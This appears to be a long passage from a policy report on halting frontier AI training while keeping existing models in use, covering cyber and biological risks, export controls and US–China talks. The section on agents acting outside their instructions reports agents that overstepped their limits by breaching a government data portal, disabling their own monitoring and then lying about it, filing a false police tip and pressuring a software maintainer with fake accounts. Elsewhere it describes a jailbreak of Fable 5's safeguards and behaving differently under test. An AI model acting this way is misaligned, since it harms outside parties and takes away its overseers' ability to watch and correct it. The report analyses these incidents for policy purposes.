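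The think tank IFP proposes that the government specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that passed that level would have incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as running models for users and developing new applications. This approach avoids restricting research that turns out to be harmless, but it works only if someone measures the research accurately and in time.

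### Where should the law draw the line?

The simplest rule would let a company run its models freely for customers but limit its internal use of them. Auditors would only have to confirm that the customers were real and that nothing came back to the company as training data, without judging the purpose of each job. Larsen and Dean count coding agents, evaluations and rollouts as internal inference, so the rule would cover most of the activities in this section.

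A limit on all internal inference would also cover a company's use of its models to answer legal questions, look for intruders in its network and test its own safeguards. Meanwhile, a customer can use a rented model for AI research, and may be another AI developer. Larsen and Dean therefore divide internal inference further, by whether it significantly helps capabilities, and they classify customer use that feeds into training separately. Their categories fit the risk better, but they bring back the disputes about purpose that a simple division between internal and customer use was supposed to avoid.

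A workable definition could count a computation as training if it adjusts a model's weights or if its outputs are used to adjust them. This would include rollouts, their scoring and synthetic data, as well as attempts the developer discarded. Ordinary conversations, written memory and safety tests would remain inference unless someone later trained on them. Because that training may happen months afterwards, the law should add the compute used to produce the data to a model's total when the training takes place, and require the developer to show where its data came from. Compute used to produce data during a halt would then count against whatever limit applied when the developer trained on that data.

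AI research doesn't fit this definition, because it produces ideas. The European Commission leaves out compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans." That exception made sense when people drew all the lessons, but it is unclear whether it applies when an AI agent runs the experiments and draws the conclusions. Counting all of that compute as training would cover nearly everything an AI company's agents do, while a halt that counted none of it would not restrict the discovery of better algorithms. A halt meant to slow that discovery needs a separate rule about research, with auditors who can see what the agents are working on.

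## What harm could models already in use still cause?

Even a well-defined halt would leave today's models in use. In 2026, hackers used some of them in attacks, and a few agents got into computer systems that nobody had asked them to touch. The known damage has mostly been small. How much it could grow during a halt depends on the kind of harm.

### Cyberattacks

A hacker usually needs a software flaw and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner didn't intend. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the ability to find and exploit flaws. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. At first, Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, which used the model to secure their software.

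In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This is good evidence of a jump in exploit writing.

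The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of model use for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over its code.

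The curl result suggests how a halt might help defenders. Once maintainers have fixed the flaws a model can find, an attacker who runs the same model on the same program will find little. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in a program, and each search finds half of those that remain. After four rounds of search and repair, about six are left. A stronger model might then find another 100 that the first could not, and the defenders would have to start again. A halt would spare them that. But attackers could still find some deeper flaws by spending more on each search, and programmers would keep introducing new ones.

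### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders had to react quickly to flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them unrepaired because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif developed working exploits with help from AI. A flaw judged harmless may therefore prove exploitable once someone examines it with a better model.

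Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Another company, Wiz, independently found both critical flaws, which made it quite plausible that an attacker would find them too. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a post from 21 October, describes two months of private work by PHP's maintainers, security companies and OpenAI to prepare the patches. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) reported that attack attempts began on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began shortly after their release.

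Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws faster than organizations could repair them. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) describes widespread warnings in the news and a rush to react by organizations in many countries, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the morning of 26 October, one laboratory's decoy servers and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Attackers took control of a researcher's decoy servers 35 times, but the researcher had deliberately made them easy to attack. The security group Unit 42 withdrew its statement that the flaws had played a part in an attack on a European government agency.

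The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that day that attackers were exploiting the flaws. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that the extent of the exploitation was unclear and that the mass attack many had expected had not happened.

Two days later, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported evidence of serious harm. The security company Dream had found that an attacker, probably linked to China, took complete control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three were in a network affiliated with the US government, where the attacker also stole login credentials. The attacker's machines contained Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and a hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. Dream inferred from the style of nearly 40 scripts that AI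 had helped write them. This evidence makes AI assistance likely, but it doesn't show that the attacker needed it.

So defenders mostly succeeded at first, but they had two months' warning, which they won't always have. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same attack route after the repairs. Many servers also run outdated versions of PHP.

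Defenders had much less time in July to fix a flaw in WordPress, the website software. A researcher at the company Searchlight Cyber directed GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to audit the WordPress source code, and the model found a way for an outsider to take over a site, according to CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks*. Searchlight Cyber reports that demonstrations of the attack were circulating within hours of the patch, and that real attacks followed in less than two days. Publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so every site that installs it late is exposed.

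A training halt that began the day after GPT-5.6 Sol was finished would have prevented none of this, and a halt today would leave attackers with everything they used in October. Starting the halt a year earlier would not have removed the problem either, since IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models already had sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025.

### The same models repair software

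OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits run a program that uses AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the first week produced hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects. Palo Alto Networks, an Anthropic partner, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (attempts to break into a system at its owner's request) in under three weeks.

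Defenders are now short of people to deal with the flaws that models report. Open-source maintainers, often few and overworked, have to separate real flaws from plausible false alarms. *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI's June announcement of the program, acknowledges that "discovery alone does not protect users". Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's main practical advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws are serious. A halt would deprive defenders of further improvements of this kind.

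Defenders would lose much more if a government also withdrew the existing models. A maintainer would no longer have a frontier model to check code with, while an attacker could keep using a downloaded one. In computer security, this is the best argument for halting training while keeping existing models in use.

### Biological weapons

An AI model might help someone grow a virus who otherwise wouldn't know how. The best public test of that danger is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block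 dangerous biological requests.

The participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that imitate the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with anything from moderate hindrance to considerable help.

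The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its planners had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Even modest help from AI would matter if enough people tried to make a biological weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people try each year and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 9.5 percent. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to about 13 percent.

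The result is even weaker evidence about newer models. Participants mainly used the models of mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Those models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily spot the mistakes. If later models make fewer of them, the same novices might get further. A trained biologist could have caught many of the errors even in 2025. The participants also had only four hours of instruction in using AI, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

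Some features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack would be. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials. They also completed separate tasks, some simplified, and never had to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Anthropic's judgments about its own models are more recent and more worrying. The company sets a lower risk threshold for help with existing types of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

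These judgments don't contradict the trial, because the companies were judging what a model could contribute, whereas the trial measured what beginners achieved with older models. Governments would learn more than they can from either if another trial used current models and included some trained biologists.

If Anthropic is right, a halt now would come between the two thresholds. It would not reduce the help existing models can give with known weapons, but it would delay models that could help design new ones. New weapons are probably the greater danger, because vaccines, tests and screening lists for known pathogens may not work against a novel one.

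### Agents that act outside their instructions

An agent can cause harm even if nobody misuses it. It may get around an obstacle in a way its user would have forbidden. AI companies disclosed many such cases in 2026, mostly from their own tests and internal work.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them dating from May or June, according to "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (Fortune, October 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

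"OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (ABC News, October 2026) describes two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Even an agent that is merely over-persistent can disable monitoring that would have caught its later mistakes.

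Anthropic reported similar behavior in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026) described one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model, so this kind of fault isn't confined to the frontier.

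These disclosures show that the behavior happens, but readers can't tell much about how often it happens from 19 cases without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. The count also leaves out any cases the companies missed.

In July, during a hacking test with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI, the British government's testing institute, says no harm resulted. AISI could examine this incident more closely because it occurred in a test that AISI could repeat.

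AISI then replayed the scenario with varied details. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, according to AISI's "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026). When AISI separately asked the model about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful, so a test that only asked about right and wrong would have missed the problem. Anthropic, in "An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident" (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

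| Evidence | Setting | What the agent did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare case | Incident on a live government system | Breached a data portal | Minor direct effects, according to the prime minister |
| OpenAI, monitoring cases | Routine instructions | Weakened safety monitoring; one agent denied it | None reported |
| Anthropic's review | Evaluations and internal use | Acted on real websites without permission | Minimal, according to Anthropic |
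| AISI's July test | Hacking test, internet on, safeguards off | Attacked a real project and pressured its maintainer | None, according to AISI |

A halt would prevent more capable models from having these faults, such as the stronger version Amodei fears of the agent swarm that attacked systems without being told to. But it could also delay a fix. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. If better training explains the change, a halt without an exception for repairs would preserve faults that developers know how to reduce.

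Better training may not fully explain AISI's result, because the newer models' outputs also mentioned being tested more often. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave worse in real use. Until researchers can separate the two explanations, the result is weak evidence that more training makes agents safer.

### State and criminal use

Governments and criminals already use current models for work that doesn't need a more capable one. By OpenAI's account, Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and ran a front research center in Latin America, where the local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Iranian operators used seven false journalist identities to publish or republish nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI banned the accounts in October, The Record reported in "OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian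 influence ops that used ChatGPT" (October 2026).

Some of the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media appear to have drawn little attention. ChatGPT made writing easier, but the operators still had to find outlets and readers, which a better model would not automatically provide. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detected on its own service, so the total is probably higher.

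AI has also automated espionage. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 in an operation against about thirty targets. The group had built its own software around the model, which carried out most of the operation. That model is now a year old, and the same method would presumably work better with the newer models that a halt would leave in use.

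There is less public evidence on military use. RUSI mentions reports that AI models supported the US operation to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, but such reports don't show how much difference the models made. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company wanted assurances against both uses and that the government refused any restrictions. The dispute shows that both sides take these uses seriously, but not that either use is happening.

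Surveillance is perhaps the clearest example of a harm that existing models are good enough to cause. A security service may already collect far more messages than its staff can read. By the rule of thumb from the first section, the hypothetical model with 500 billion weights needs about 10^20 FLOP to read a million messages of 100 tokens each. A single chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could do that in about three days. The model would make mistakes, but a government that wanted to intimidate its critics might tolerate a few false accusations.

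A training halt would hardly affect any of this, and might even make it worse by freeing training chips for inference. Governments would need other laws to limit surveillance and military use, and governments that want to use AI in these ways are unlikely to pass such laws.

### Models that nobody can recall

If someone finds a new danger in an open-weight model a year after its release, the developer can publish a warning or a safer version, but the copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

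Users can also remove the safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests largely because post-training taught it to, and further training can weaken or undo this. Fine-tuning the same hypothetical model on 100 million tokens would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 3 percent of the level at which the MIRI treaty would start to require approval. A halt could outlaw the removal of safeguards at any scale, but inspectors looking for large clusters of chips would have little chance of noticing such a small run.

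Recalling open-weight models would also be politically difficult, because much of the world builds on them. RUSI notes that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Singapore's national AI program builds on Qwen. It also expects American restrictions on access to push more countries toward open-weight models.

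How dangerous these models are depends on how far they trail the frontier. The usual published estimate is "months", which RUSI describes as widely cited but poorly supported. In June, RUSI found that some open-weight models were closing in on the frontier in hacking tests, but closed models were still better at writing the hardest exploits. The same month, the security researcher Bruce Schneier predicted that other models would match Mythos within months and that open ones would take slightly longer, as quoted in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*. He added that smaller open models could already match Mythos's performance with more sophisticated prompting.

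Later events roughly fit that prediction. In April, Mythos Preview caused alarm partly because it could attack web browsers. By the end of the year, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox, as the Epoch AI test mentioned earlier showed. The lag on that one task was therefore eight months or less. But finding a new flaw is a different task from writing an attack for a known one, so the Firefox result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview overall. GLM-5.3 was also still well behind GPT-6 Astra on the circuit-layout test described earlier.

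The lag matters because a halt could stop open-weight models from catching up. If training continues, someone will probably publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos 5.2 in 2027, and after that no company or government could withdraw that level of ability. A worldwide halt with a low ceiling, like the MIRI treaty's, would prevent this as long as nobody published or stole the weights of an existing frontier model. A ceiling at today's frontier would not prevent it, because open-weight developers could still train models up to that level.

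The timing of a halt therefore has a lasting effect on this danger, because a government that halts training a year late can still restrict the strongest models on company servers but can't retrieve any that someone published in the meantime.

### Which harms would grow during a halt?

If nobody trained stronger models, the harms from existing ones would change in different directions:

| Likely direction | Harm | Main reason |
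|---|---|---|
| Stays roughly level | Help with known biological weapons | The model's knowledge is fixed, and an attacker still needs skill, materials and a laboratory |
| Stays roughly level | Influence campaigns | Readers' attention is scarcer than text |
| Grows with wider use | Agents acting outside their instructions | More agents do more tasks with more access |
| Grows with wider use | Surveillance | Reading and sorting records gets cheaper |
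| Grows with wider use | Misuse of open-weight models | More people learn to use them and build better tools around them |
| Shrinks as defenses improve | Attacks through flaws that existing models can find | A repaired flaw stays repaired once people install the patch |

The biological entry is the least certain. The risk could rise as users get better at drawing on a model's knowledge, even if that knowledge stays the same. People in Hong and colleagues' trial might have improved in this way with more than four hours of instruction. Screening DNA orders could lower the risk.

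Agent accidents could grow fastest. The world's capacity to run agents has recently more than quadrupled each year, and if that continued and accidents rose in step, they would too. Even the more pessimistic version of the earlier worked example assumed only a doubling. Most accidents would probably remain minor, but companies are also giving agents more access to accounts and machines, so the same mistake may do more damage later.

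In the first months of a halt, existing models might help cyberattackers more than defenders, because attackers can use a new flaw at once, whereas thousands of organizations each have to install the repair. Over several years, the advantage should pass to defenders of well-maintained software, because they would already have tested their code against the models attackers use. Old routers, hospital equipment and abandoned websites would benefit much less, because often nobody is responsible for updating them.

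## Would the separation make states more secure?

A government deciding whether to join a halt would consider how it would fare against its rivals. A halt on training alone would stop those rivals from training stronger models, but they could still use their existing models against that government.

### What a state could gain

The main attraction of a halt for a state is that it would stop a rival's next model without restricting the state's own use of AI. Its hospitals, companies and armed forces would keep the tools they have, and its AI companies could keep selling abroad. Those sales also bring influence, because a country that runs its public services on American models has a reason to stay on good terms with the United States.

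Planning would also become easier. In a race, an intelligence agency has to guess what models a rival will have in a year. Under a halt that everyone obeyed, it could study the rival's released models and fix the weaknesses in its own networks that those models could exploit. Surprises would come only from cheating, models the rival had kept secret, and better ways of using existing models.

US export policy already has a similar aim. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate business, but not to exploit it in ways that threaten US security. A finished model can be run for legitimate business or in ways that threaten US security.

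### Inference as a source of power

If two states have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can set ten times as many agents to work on the other's networks. It could instead give each agent ten times as much computation. By Ord's rule, this is about equivalent to training the model with five times as much compute, until the model's performance plateaus.

Extra chips matter more for some tasks than for others. The hypothetical model with 500 billion weights could read 100 million short messages a day on about 290 chips, so a state with few chips can watch its citizens almost as closely as a state with many. Searching a rival's software for flaws and researching weapons have no natural limit on how many chips they can use, although weapons research may run short of laboratories and test sites before it runs short of chips.

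A halt would not cover some kinds of military AI. Training a model to recognize vehicles in drone footage takes far less compute than training a chatbot, and probably too little to require approval under the MIRI treaty.

After a halt, states would therefore compete over chips rather than models. The United States, which has far more AI chips than China, would stop extending its lead in models but keep its lead in running them. Moving training chips to inference would widen that lead, since the state with the most training chips would gain the most. China would no longer worry about American models pulling further ahead, but it could reduce its disadvantage only by making or buying more chips. It might well refuse to halt, or demand chips in return for agreeing. Selling China those chips could win its consent, but the United States would lose much of its remaining advantage.

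### How export rules have drawn the line

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, were meant to target training. They restricted chips that combined high computing power with a fast interconnect (the network that links chips), because thousands of chips must exchange data constantly to train a large model. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then sold versions to China that exchanged data more slowly. BIS later concluded that these versions offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a report on The Republic of Agora (2025).

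CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the loopholes: developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and manufacturers could understate the interconnect speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later. The government dropped interconnect speed as a test in October 2023, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried a broader approach, the AI Diffusion Framework. It required a license, with exceptions, to export advanced chips or the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations anywhere in the world, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The exceptions depended on the country. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 18 allies could get chips fairly freely, most other countries could get a limited amount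 of compute, and states under a US arms embargo, including China, were excluded.

The framework would have come close to separating training from use. A country in the middle group could use American models over the internet, though it would have had trouble buying enough chips to train rivals, and the weights would have stayed under American control. But in May 2025, just before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that formal rescission came only in November 2026. The rescission removed most of the framework, including the export category for model weights.

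US policy on selling chips to China has changed direction more than once. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier US limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In January 2026 the administration moved to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse such sales, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers each application separately.

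### Are some chips safe to sell?

The best case for selling the H20 was that it suits inference better than training. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each new token, so memory speed often sets the pace. Training handles many tokens at once and depends more on arithmetic. Nvidia's published specifications show how much the H20 gives up:

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
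|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.4 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 |

The H20 is a poor training chip because it has only 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed, though it has 83 percent of its memory speed. The training run in the first section's example took 29 days on 100,000 chips, each working at about the speed an H200 achieves in practice. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H20s would need about 194 days, and finishing in 29 days would take about 670,000 H20s. Relying on H20s therefore makes training slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it, and CSIS's account of the 2022 rules suggests that determined developers will accept the delay and expense.

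Reinforcement learning weakens the case further, because rollouts occupied about four-fifths of the chips in Reflection's run. A Chinese developer could produce rollouts and synthetic data on H20s and save its better chips for updating the weights. A chip that only ran finished models would also still be useful for hacking and espionage.

Exporting inference chips would make more sense during a verified halt than it does now, because a country that wanted to cheat would need several times as many chips, which would be harder to hide. But the chips would have to be weak at arithmetic as well as at exchanging data.

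None of this supports selling the H200 to China, because the chip does arithmetic as fast as the H100. The January rule relies on screening and on limits to quantity and performance, not on a claim that the H200 is safe because it suits inference. Sales to China may not exceed half the number of units sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, whether for training or inference.

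Those limits would still permit a lot of training. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could sell China 500,000. A developer that could link them all efficiently would be able to perform 10^26 operations in about six days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that these sales increase China's ability to develop better frontier models.

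So far the legal sales have mattered less than either side expected. A senior Commerce official told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The quantity was small even though the same official had pushed to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

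Restricted chips seem to have reached China in much larger numbers by other routes. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up there. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips. The estimate comes from one research firm's data, but even a fraction of it would far exceed a "very small quantity".

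### The rules in late 2026

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a license to obtain advanced chips wherever it operates, Hogan Lovells reports. But BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing power over the internet, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not legally have bought without a license.

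A new rule, in force since 19 November, narrows this gap. Suppliers need a license for chips that they know will go into a data center anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of compute to companies based in China or other embargoed states. Existing data centers of this kind have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

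"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H200, that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. In a year, those chips could perform just under 10^25 operations, close to the EU's threshold for systemic risk and well above the MIRI treaty's ceiling.

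The rule is meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models, according to its text as quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The license requirement also covers inference, except for recommendation systems for online shops and social media, but it may restrict training more in practice. The threshold applies to a single data center or a group that operates as one. A company that serves a finished model can spread the work over many unconnected sites, each below the limit, whereas pretraining needs the chips together. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running inference abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

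Congress may go further. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The act would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

### The June 2026 order

The US government had already restricted remote use of a finished model in June, much more abruptly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners. Three days later, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign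 employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government feared that hostile users could do the same, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

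Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reports that every model the company tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If the claim is right, the order didn't deny foreign attackers any capability they would have gained from the bypass. Someone might still have found a more serious bypass.

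Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. The company says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the government called "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a letter described by DW, the Commerce secretary linked the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic also promised to give the government computing power for its research and earlier access to new models for testing.

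The order was almost the reverse of the separation, since it withdrew a finished model and left Anthropic free to train a stronger one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the use of export controls. The order also showed that a government can remove a model from its company's servers within hours. Governments would keep that power over closed models during a halt, and might need it if someone discovered a serious danger in one. But Anthropic's objection to the process was reasonable. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and argued that a law should set out how, with clear technical grounds.

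### Distillation and theft

A state can also obtain a rival's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of the rival's model. This remains possible if existing models stay in use. Companies can close the accounts of users who ask suspiciously many questions, but a determined state can spread its questions over thousands of accounts or buy the answers from legitimate customers. Distillation would be much more useful for catching up with the best models than for surpassing them.

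Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself. At two bytes per weight, the hypothetical model with 500 billion weights is a one-terabyte file, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. The thief could then run the model without the company's monitoring and train it to stop refusing requests.

A halt would make stealing a model more rewarding. While training continues, a stolen model falls behind the frontier within months, but under a halt it could stay among the best for years. But companies would also have more time to secure a fixed set of files, which is one purpose of Anthropic's six-week delay. Because a thief needs to succeed only once, a government that wanted the separation to protect its lead would have to require that security work.

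### Would an American halt slow China too?

Supporters of a domestic halt can argue that it would improve security. Chinese developers learn from American models, both by distilling them and by seeing which methods work, and a halt would leave them with no new American models to learn from. Export controls would still limit their access to chips.

If Chinese developers depend on imitating American models, a halt could slow them considerably and still end the American lead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the best Chinese developer is six months behind and keeps pace with the frontier, but owes half its speed to imitation. If American companies stop, it reaches the frontier in six months, because it can still copy their existing models. After that it advances at half speed. Two years into the halt, it is ahead by the equivalent of nine months of normal progress, compared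 with 18 months if it had not depended on imitation.

Amodei's warning against letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first is a serious argument against a halt by one country. A dictatorship with much better models than everyone else could use them to watch its own people and threaten its neighbors, and democracies might never get the chance to catch up. This risk limits how far American companies can slow down on their own, since a lead of about six months leaves them little room.

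The argument is weaker against a halt that also binds China, because neither state could then build a much stronger model first. A defender of Amodei's position could reply that a closed government could cheat more easily. Whether it could avoid detection depends on inspection, which the next section examines.

### What the Trump–Xi talks produced

The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but the talks have not addressed training. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026).

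President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US issued its rule on renting chips just before the trip, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026).

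An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding if an agent from one country broke into the other's systems. The promise about military decisions covers only how states use AI, so both could still train whatever they liked. Neither government has publicly offered to stop training if the other does.

### The nuclear bargain

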